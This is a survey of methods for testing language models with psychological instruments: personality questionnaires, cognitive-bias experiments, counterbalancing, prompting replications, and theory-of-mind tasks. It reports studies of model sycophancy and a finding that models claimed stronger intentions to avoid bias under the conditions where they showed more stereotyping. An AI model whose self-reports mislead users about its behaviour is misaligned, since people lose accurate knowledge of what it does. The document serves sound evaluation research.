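These are averages over the eight models, and individual results varied widely. For the long Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was 0.90 for the largest Qwen 3 model and −0.50 for the larger Gemma model. With only five traits to rank, swapping two neighbouring traits can change the correlation by 0.1, so the single-model figures are not very reliable. The gap between the averages is more reliable, and it was statistically significant for both values and traits.

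Song and colleagues then asked why the questionnaires agree so well with each other. When given a questionnaire item and the definition of a construct, the models were good at telling whether the item measured that construct, but they were close to chance when judging the replies. The researchers also rewrote 84 items to make the construct less obvious. For example, they changed "Is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say.

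The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers to the long Big Five questionnaire before the rewriting, and 24% afterwards. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. This directly supports the objection about wording, at least for the Big Five, though some of the fall could also be because the rewritten items measured the traits less well.

The replies are a better criterion than many, because the dataset links them to human questionnaire scores. In a check on people whose data had not been used to make the links, those with a given value or trait profile identified more with the matching replies. The weak point is the use of probabilities, because the probability of a text depends on its length, vocabulary and style as well as on the values it expresses. The main result held when replies were scored by the average probability per word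 fragment. This controls for length but not for style, so differences in phrasing could still hide a real preference for, say, cautious advice.

Song and colleagues also tried eight demographic personas, such as a right-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the resulting changes in values with real group differences from the European Social Survey. On the long values questionnaire, the changes resembled the human differences, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, but were more than three times as large. The personas also changed which replies were likely, but those changes did not resemble the human differences, with an average similarity of −0.03.

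### Personality and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used behavioural tasks from psychology. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then took part in four kinds of task:

- a card game in which turning over more cards risks a penalty
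- matching names from different social groups with positive or negative words, to measure stereotyping
- answering factual questions and giving its confidence twice, to measure two aspects of honesty
- answering moral dilemmas before and after hearing a user's contrary opinion, to measure sycophancy

The researchers used human studies to predict the direction of each relationship between a trait and a task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all relationships, significant or not, 68% matched the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance.

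Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three prompting methods from earlier research. The effect on questionnaire answers was very large. When they used regression to distinguish the agreeable persona from the default one, self-reported agreeableness had standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, while sycophancy had coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona high in self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game. The social media posts of Serapio-García and colleagues therefore don't settle whether scores agree with behaviour, because an instructed personality can be clear in a model's writing and still hardly affect whether the model gives in to a user.

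The results for default answers are harder to interpret. The researchers analysed each model separately, using 27 runs that differed in temperature, random seed and system prompt, so much of the variation in each model's extraversion score was noise. The questionnaire and the task also took place in separate conversations. Even if a model had a perfectly stable personality, there was little reason to expect more risk-taking in runs with slightly higher extraversion scores. Counting only the direction of each relationship gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

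### More specific questions

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, accepted that using broad traits and separate conversations had made the test hard. Their follow-up used 11 models and similar tasks but added questions about attitudes and intentions towards the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The models completed the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two.

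| Behaviour | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Part of the 0.40 correlation arose because the questionnaire influenced behaviour in the task. Its questions described a way of behaving, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a way of behaving when asked to evaluate it.

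Separate conversations remove that influence. Nine of the 11 models then no longer showed an overall positive relationship between what they reported and what they did. One of them was Qwen 235B, the apparent exception in the earlier study, whose average correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear relationship, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.66.

The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the shared conversation and its behaviour under matching settings in a separate one. This explains the result for sycophancy, where the correlation was about zero and there was no stable difference between settings for any questionnaire to predict. Stereotyping was extremely stable, but models reported a stronger intention to avoid bias under the settings where they gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count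 this reversal as consistent with human research, in which people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, but a user who believed the stated intention would still be misled.

Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models. The researchers therefore recommend predicting a model's behaviour in use by asking about the specific behaviour and observing it in a conversation without the questionnaire.

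## Telling a robust cognitive effect from an artefact of the task

Many psychological tests given to language models are experiments. The researcher gives the model two versions of a task that differ in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. A cognitive effect is the difference in results between the two versions.

Framing is a well-known example. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group chose between the same options described as deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second, so the framing effect was 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

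Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. A common measure is

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If people who first see the number 20 give a median estimate of 35, and people who first see 80 give a median of 65, the index is 30/60, or 0.5. It would be 0 if they ignored the anchor and 1 if they copied it.

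When an effect is measured as the difference between two conditions, anything that shifts the answers equally in both cancels out. This is an advantage over a single score, but it doesn't help if the conditions also differ in a way the researcher didn't intend.

### When the gamble is always option B

Suppose a researcher offers a model 100 choices between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The certain payment is always option A and the gamble is always option B. The model picks the gamble 80 times, so it appears risk-seeking.

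The researcher then swaps the labels in half of the problems. The model picks the gamble in 40 of the 50 problems where it is labelled B, but in only 10 of the 50 where it is labelled A. Overall, it picks the gamble in 50 of the 100 problems, so the apparent preference for risk disappears. The model was favouring the letter B, the same label bias that distorts questionnaire answers.

Swapping the labels in this way is called counterbalancing. Framing experiments need it too. If the certain option is A in both frames, this model will choose it 20% of the time in each, and the measured framing effect will correctly be zero. If it is A in the gain frame and B in the loss frame, the measured effect will be 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60, even though the frame had no influence on the model's choices.

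Option B is usually the second option, so a preference for the letter can be hard to distinguish from a preference for the position. A researcher has to vary the labels and the order independently to separate the two, such as by listing B before A in some problems. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that Grok 3 always took the first option when asked for an arbitrary choice, whatever its label. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeated its experiments with seven pairs of labels, including Roman numerals and a circle and square, which is a good check on the effect of labels but doesn't address position.

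The example above is close to the worst case, because the two options have the same expected value. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse and nearly always rejected an investment that had both a lower return and a higher risk. Moving an option could change how strongly a model favoured it, but changed the choice mainly when the model was close to indifferent. A test of risk preference should therefore include some gambles that are clearly better or worse than the certain payment.

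Counterbalancing also has a trap of its own:

| Model | Picks gamble when it is B | Picks gamble when it is A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers gambles | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Averaging across label orders cannot distinguish a model that ignores the question from one that finds the options equally good. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found this problem in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and collected 40 responses per model to each, half in each label order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 responses in each order, so each option averaged exactly 50%.

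The remedy is to report how often a model's most common letter stays the same when the labels are swapped. For an indifferent model, this would happen by chance on about 34% of the dilemmas. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it happened on all 18 when the model ran through software that left little room for reasoning, but on only 22% with reasoning switched on. A researcher who looked only at the averages from the first run would have called the model neutral on nearly every dilemma.

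### Other wordings and new items

Testing several paraphrases of a prompt helps rule out effects that depend on one particular wording. In a 2026 study of eleven biases in eight models, Pagliaro separated the uncertainty due to random variation from the uncertainty due to the prompt's wording. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), the uncertainty due to wording was larger for most of the biases. Many effects were statistically significant when the analysis used individual trials but failed a stricter test across wordings.

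A model that recognises the disease problem could reproduce the human pattern from memory even when the item is paraphrased, because textbooks describe the problem along with its results. Researchers can check for this by writing new items with the same structure but different content. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, warns that small changes to a famous item aren't enough, because a model may associate the new word with the one it replaced.

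Bose's study compared textbook tasks with newly written ones and varied whether the prompt named the experiment. One task came from Solomon Asch's research on conformity, in which participants heard other people unanimously give a wrong answer before judging which of several lines matched a reference line. About a third of the participants' answers went along with the group. In Bose's version, the model read the others' answers in a transcript. The new items replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

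| Model and prompt | Textbook task | New items |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment not named | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment named | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, experiment named, agreeable persona | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment named, agreeable persona | 96.7% | 85.8% |

The figures are the percentages of answers that followed the group's mistake. The Llama result would have looked like a successful replication if only the textbook task had been used, but it almost disappeared on new items. It also matters whether the prompt names the experiment, because gpt-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI) ignored the group unless the prompt said that this was a conformity study. Some of its answers stated the correct length before following the group. The model may have been playing an experimental subject, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction.

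New items rule out recall of a specific text, but not knowledge of how such an experiment usually turns out. In the same study, gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect of 0.02 when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the effect was 0.62 on the textbook disease problem and 0.79 on a new, non-medical one. If the effect came from rote memory, it should have been larger on the textbook problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learned the general script of a framing experiment. However, each version used only one scenario, so the difference between the two effects may come from the scenarios themselves.

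A language model may also show a bias because it has read about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three meta-analyses on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The meta-analyses estimated that losses weigh 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains. The models showed more loss aversion when choosing between lotteries if the abstract reported a stronger effect. However, the prompt instructed them to use only the information provided, so this is weaker evidence about what models absorb from papers in their training data.

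Another of their experiments used two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and swapped the names between conditions to control for any preference for one name. The prompt said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which isn't evidence of which currency they prefer, since 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen. Recall of a published result can't easily explain this, because the currencies don't exist.

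### Control conditions

A control condition removes the feature thought to produce the effect and leaves everything else in place. If the effect remains, something else is causing it. Roberts and colleagues looked for structural priming and found that most of the effect had another cause.

Ivanova describes a case in which researchers found the problem late. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense, asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too small", "it" is the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes "it" the trophy. By 2020, language models were answering over 90% of the questions correctly. Elazar and colleagues then deleted the part of each sentence needed to work out the answer. The models still did better than chance, so they had been getting some of the answers from associations between words.

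Anchoring needs a different control, because following a number can be sensible. Bose's anchoring index for gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0 for general knowledge questions and about 0.95 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. But the anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantities. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a better design, in which the same number comes either from a random generator or from a reliable source. Moving towards the reliable number is a good use of evidence, so only movement towards the random one is clearly a bias.

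Experiments that found no effect in people are also useful controls, because a high replication rate is less impressive if the model tends to show effects even where people don't. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 also often produced significant effects where the original study had found none.

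Refusals can also create a difference between conditions. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups in a named experiment, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and 2.5% of the time with an agreeable one. If only the remaining answers were compared, a difference could come from a change in favouritism, a change in which prompts the model answered, or both. Bose's software initially counted the refusals as unreadable output because they contained curly apostrophes.

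### Several model families and enough items

Repeating an experiment on models from several developers rules out a quirk of one company's training as the cause of the result. Naming the conformity experiment had a large effect on gpt-oss-120B but hardly any on either Llama model without a persona. However, agreement between models can't rule out a flaw in the test items, because every model receives the same ones.

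The number of items also limits how far a result generalises, because an effect usually varies from one item to another. With five items, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if it is at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the effect across items. That threshold falls to about 0.5 times with 30 items and 0.3 times with 100.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, collected 12,350 responses on six biases but used only five items per bias. The largest average effect, for loss aversion, was not statistically significant because it varied so much across the five items. Kraishan correctly used the item as the unit of analysis. Treating every response as independent would have made the evidence for this effect look overwhelming.

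### What the early experiments found

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic decision problems. It solved many of them about as well as people or better, and showed some of the same biases, but it failed a causal reasoning task. Small changes to the vignettes could also make its answers much worse, which suggests that it had partly relied on familiar wording.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested OpenAI's models on reflection problems, which have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. As the models grew from GPT-1 to GPT-3, they increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly gave the right ones, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning. *Machine Psychology*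 notes that human-like biases largely disappeared in several such comparisons, and suggests that the problems may no longer challenge the models or may have leaked into the training data.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for effects that psychologists usually measure with reaction times. A model's response time is a poor measure of how difficult a question is for it, so they used its confidence instead, defined as the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct answer as a share of the probability it gave to all the relevant answers. GPT-3 was nearly certain of everything on the original tasks, so they often made them harder by putting spaces between the letters of a word.

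| Effect in people | Result in GPT-3 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Priming: recognising a word is easier after a related word | Confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.76 for four-letter words | No benefit when the related word simply stood before the question |
| Distance: comparing things is easier when they are further apart | Confidence rose with distance for numbers and animal sizes | Absent for letters, reversed for months |
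| SNARC: small numbers go with left, large ones with right | Confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.91 when the pairing matched | Reversed in an odd-or-even task where size was irrelevant |
| Size congruity: comparing sizes is easier when the larger thing is in larger print | Confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for animals, with capitals as the larger print | Reversed for numbers in one of two wordings |
| Anchoring | None: average estimates of 41.5 after small anchors and 41.3 after large ones | Slightly reversed in the other three versions |

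SNARC stands for "spatial–numerical association of response codes". Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 shows the first four effects but not anchoring. They doubt it copied the four from psychology papers, because it would have had to turn statements about people's reaction times into its own answer probabilities. That is a reasonable argument against simple recall, but ordinary word associations could still explain the priming result.

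Shaki and colleagues tested only GPT-3 and got more data by changing details such as punctuation. They treated these variations as separate observations in their statistical tests, although the SNARC results come from only seven or eight number words. The exceptions also show that several effects depend on the wording.

The anchoring result is hard to compare with human studies. GPT-3 had to estimate the length of a string of symbols in computer code, and in two of the four versions the anchor was a number assigned to an unrelated variable. In the usual human experiment, participants first judge whether the true value is above or below the anchor, which makes them consider it as a possible answer.

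### Which effects survive in newer models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the more recent tests. It covers 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million responses, generated from 220 scenario templates. The models' average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Adding detail to the prompt reduced availability bias, the tendency to judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution, the tendency to blame behaviour on character, by up to 8.8%.

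These percentages come from single conditions, so they are not cognitive effects in the sense used here. In one example, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, and choosing the second is scored as framing bias. A model that chose at random would appear biased half the time, and a model that was bad at subtraction might also appear biased. To isolate framing, the researchers would need to compare this with a version that describes both surgeons in the same terms. In another example, a model is scored as biased if it takes 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average, but ordinary caution would lead to the same choice.

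Kraishan measured differences between conditions in seven model versions from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models answered management scenarios on scales of 7 or 11 options. The score is how far a model's answers shift between the two versions of a scenario, as a fraction of the whole scale. It is positive if they shift in the same direction as people's answers.

| Bias | Average shift | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant across items? |
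|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 | Yes, reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 | No |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven. The shift was about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Kraishan also reports a standardised effect of 1.89, but this divides the shift by its variation across items, models and settings, so it can't be compared with effect sizes from human studies, which usually divide by the variation between people.

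The reversals are harder to believe. Kraishan argues that they are unlikely to be an accident of item sampling because they were consistent across models, but all the models saw the same five items per bias. Kraishan also suggests that maximising expected value would produce the loss aversion result. If so, the two versions of those items must differ in expected value, and changing the answer would be correct. Two other studies used different items and mostly found no reversal of the framing effect. In Bose's study, the effect without a persona was close to zero when the prompt didn't name the experiment and positive when it did. It reversed only with a persona described as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. Zhang and Ma found that three DeepSeek models, playing real people, avoided risk about equally in both frames.

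Zhang and Ma tested whether their models reproduced 16 effects found in the people they were simulating. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and the other five models each reproduced between five and seven. Those five reversed the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. In Bose's study, sunk cost never moved the answers by more than 0.02, whereas the human effect would have been about 0.35.

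Anchoring has held up best, though its size varies widely. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive effects in six open models, using alternative questions to reduce the role of memorised ones. Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found less anchoring among reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites a study by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor.

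In Kraishan's study, more reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of the six biases, but some of the models barely varied in how much they reasoned. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens (words or word fragments) whatever limit the researcher set. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant.

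*Behavioral Economics of AI* repeated many human experiments on several model families. More advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as probabilities, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. If this pattern holds up, we shouldn't expect better reasoning to remove every bias.

### Five prompting claims put to the test

The same checks apply to claims that a certain phrase improves a model's answers. In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to replicate five such claims (*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, 2024). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Because many benchmark questions contain errors, they hand-picked 750 sound ones, 150 from each of five reasoning benchmarks.

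| Claim | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy | Average improvement of 36% | No average change |
| Assigning an expert role improves answers | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Models answer worse for less educated users | Lower accuracy on factual questions | No significant difference |
| Emotional appeals improve accuracy | Relative improvement of 115% | 1% improvement, not significant |
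| Repeating the question improves accuracy | Average gains of 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant only for the two Llama 3 models |

The last row is the one partial success. The original study had also reported a gain for GPT-3.5, which did not replicate.

The 115% figure came from choosing the best of 11 emotional phrases. Vaugrante and colleagues used the original data to average over all the phrases and got 4.4% on the same tasks. Choosing the best result inflates the estimate even when no phrase has any effect. If the measured effects of 11 useless phrases each have a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best phrase will appear to help by nearly 5 points on average.

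The null results are good evidence against very large gains on these benchmarks, at least where the models had room to improve, but they can't exclude the small gains originally claimed in the question-repeating study. In each cell of the design, one model answers the same 150 questions with and without the phrase. If the model gets 70% right without the phrase, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 14 percentage points. It would detect a true gain of 3 points only about 9% of the time, or 25% of the time with all 750 questions.

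A paired test could have detected more effects. The reported statistics match a chi-squared test that treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both sets answer the same questions. Suppose adding a phrase corrects 12 wrong answers out of 150 and makes three right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 70% to 76%. An ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.24. McNemar's test, which uses only the 15 answers that changed, gives 0.035.

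There are also 180 cells, counting two versions of the education prompt, so up to about nine could be significant by chance. In one cell, step-by-step prompting lowers Llama 3 70B's accuracy on one benchmark by 11 points, but the p-value is only slightly below 0.05, so this may well be noise.

The step-by-step result has another explanation, which is that newer models often reason without being asked, so many answers in the control condition already involved reasoning. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters without the step-by-step phrase and 931 with it, and its accuracy hardly changed. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that the phrase didn't help GPT-3.5 much either, although that model often answered without reasoning. For GPT-4o, the experiment tests whether the phrase adds anything to the model's usual behaviour. Testing whether reasoning helps would require a control condition that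 prevents the model from reasoning.

### Why a robust effect can rank models badly

An effect that passes every check may still be useless for comparing models. In *The reliability paradox* (2018), Hedge, Powell and Sumner measured how consistently seven classic tasks, including a SNARC task, ranked people on two occasions. The reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were surprisingly low for well-established tasks. The researchers argue that an effect becomes established when nearly everybody shows it to a similar degree, which leaves few differences between people to measure.

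Subtracting one condition from another makes this worse. If the two conditions have equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

reliability of difference = (mean reliability of the conditions − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose two conditions each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.6. The difference between the scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6, or 0.8. Its true part has a variance of 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6, or 0.4, so the difference has a reliability of 0.5. Subtracting removes most of what the conditions share, such as a model's general tendency to choose the safe option, but leaves the noise from both.

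A task can produce a robust average effect but an unreliable ranking of models. In a hypothetical panel of 25 models, the average framing effect is 0.20, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the noise in each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.04. The average is more than 20 times its standard error, so the effect clearly exists. But the reliability of the individual scores is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0016), or 0.2, so the ranking is mostly noise. Four times as many items would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the reliability to 0.5, which is still too low to choose between models with confidence.

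At a reliability of 0.2, the scores also couldn't correlate more than about 0.45 with any other measure. Takenami and colleagues found no significant correlation between personality traits and susceptibility to anchoring in their negotiations. The two may be unrelated, but noise in both measures could also have hidden a real relationship.

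## What a correct answer on a theory of mind test shows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief story, in which a character believes something that the listener knows is false. Unlike personality items, questions about these stories have correct answers, but a model could answer them correctly without having theory of mind.

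In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) retell the best-known story. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The listener is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is "on the table", because Sally didn't see Anne move the sandwich. A child who answers "under the couch" has confused what they know with what Sally knows.

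Psychologists add control questions and control stories. A control question, such as where the sandwich really is, checks that the child followed the plot. In a true-belief control story, Sally might watch Anne move the sandwich, so the correct answer becomes "under the couch". A child who assumes that the character in these stories is always wrong will pass the original test but fail this control.

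### Three routes to one answer

Hu and colleagues give an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen by tracking her belief, by remembering that characters in such stories look in the first place, or because forks are usually in kitchens. Changing the story separates the three:

| Story | Tracks Anne's belief | Remembers the usual ending | Guesses where forks belong |
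|---|---|---|---|
| Fork moves from kitchen to bedroom while Anne is away | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Fork moves from bedroom to kitchen while Anne is away | Bedroom | Bedroom | Kitchen |
| Fork moves from kitchen to bedroom while Anne watches | Bedroom | Kitchen | Kitchen |

The first story alone can't distinguish them. New names and objects wouldn't help much either, because the familiar plot would still be there.

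### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 40 false-belief tasks written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. In half of the tasks, someone moves an object. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. The other half used misleading containers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside and reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In this early version of the paper, the best GPT-3 model, davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. The scores in this dispute are now dated, because they all come from models released by 2023.

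In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the popcorn and cat stories, which GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) had passed, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. Ullman recorded the probability the model gave to the old, now incorrect answer after each of two prompts. One asked directly what the character believed. The other asked, for the popcorn story, what Sam loves eating, now that she is delighted with the bag, and for the cat story, where the character will look for the cat.

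| Alteration | Old answer, belief prompt | Old answer, other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is inside | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
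| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The two prompts sometimes gave very different results, and so did trivial changes in formatting. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed the second prompt for the transparent bag, but later traced the failure to an accidental double space in the story.

Ullman argued that a few failures can outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and it would be odd to credit it with 99% of the ability to multiply.

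In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a revised version of the study, Kosinski replied that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks and that handpicked failures can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a child might miss an intelligence test item because they don't know what a regatta is.

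The revision also made the test much harder. Each task now had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, with two prompts per story. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task. It could no longer pass by always answering as if the character held a false belief, and random guessing between two answers on each of the eight belief prompts would get all eight right only once in 256 tries on average.

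| Model | Original tasks | Revised stories, no true-belief controls | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | Not given in the text | 75% |

The controls eliminated two-thirds of the tasks that davinci-003 had still appeared to solve. This largely supports Ullman's view of that model, regardless of any doubts about the eight handpicked stories. GPT-4 did much better. When Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time, its prediction of Sam's belief changed from popcorn to chocolate as the story introduced the label and made clear that she hadn't looked inside.

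Kosinski compared GPT-4, which solved 75% of tasks, with six-year-olds, but studies of children don't usually require 16 correct answers per task. If errors were independent, GPT-4 would need to answer about 98% of prompts correctly to solve 75% of tasks, and davinci-003 about 90% to solve 20%. The comparison with children therefore probably understates GPT-4's accuracy on single questions, and the gap between the two models looks larger than it would if each prompt were scored separately.

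### Later retests

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy on one set of stories fell from 97.5% to 0% when the stories were altered so that an object was on a box instead of in it.

Ullman had assumed that such alterations are trivial for people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did poorly too, and Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse than people. A human comparison group is necessary even for questions that look easy to the researcher.

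Kosinski's point about transparency also has some support. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which spelling out the implications of Ullman's changes fixed many of the errors. This suggests that the models often missed a step such as "the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn". However, adding that step to the story also gives the model a strong hint about the answer.

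Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, draw a different conclusion from the same kind of error. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models on theory of mind tasks, and that attributing a false belief to a character who can see into a transparent container would be a sign of this. The error doesn't establish this, because a model that didn't understand transparency would also make it. They also propose using stories with radically different structures, not just new details, which is a better way to test whether a model relies on learned patterns.

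### The faux pas test

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They ran each test in 15 separate sessions per model and gave it to about 50 people for comparison. They wrote new items for the four tests that were already public.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
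| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Hinting: understanding indirect requests | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Strange stories: explaining lies, misdirection and similar behaviour | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Faux pas | Below people | Close to zero | Above people |

Surprisingly, the last row nearly reverses the others. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, and it includes a question about the plot. The scoring depends on a fourth question, which asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

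The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered the fourth question by saying that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models couldn't infer what Lisa knew.
- They could think of the right explanation but couldn't tell that it was the most likely one.
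- They knew which explanation was most likely but were reluctant to commit to it.

To separate these, the researchers asked the models whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly without further prompting. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it still failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9% of items. If GPT-4 had been unable to make or rank the inferences, changing the question shouldn't have helped so much.

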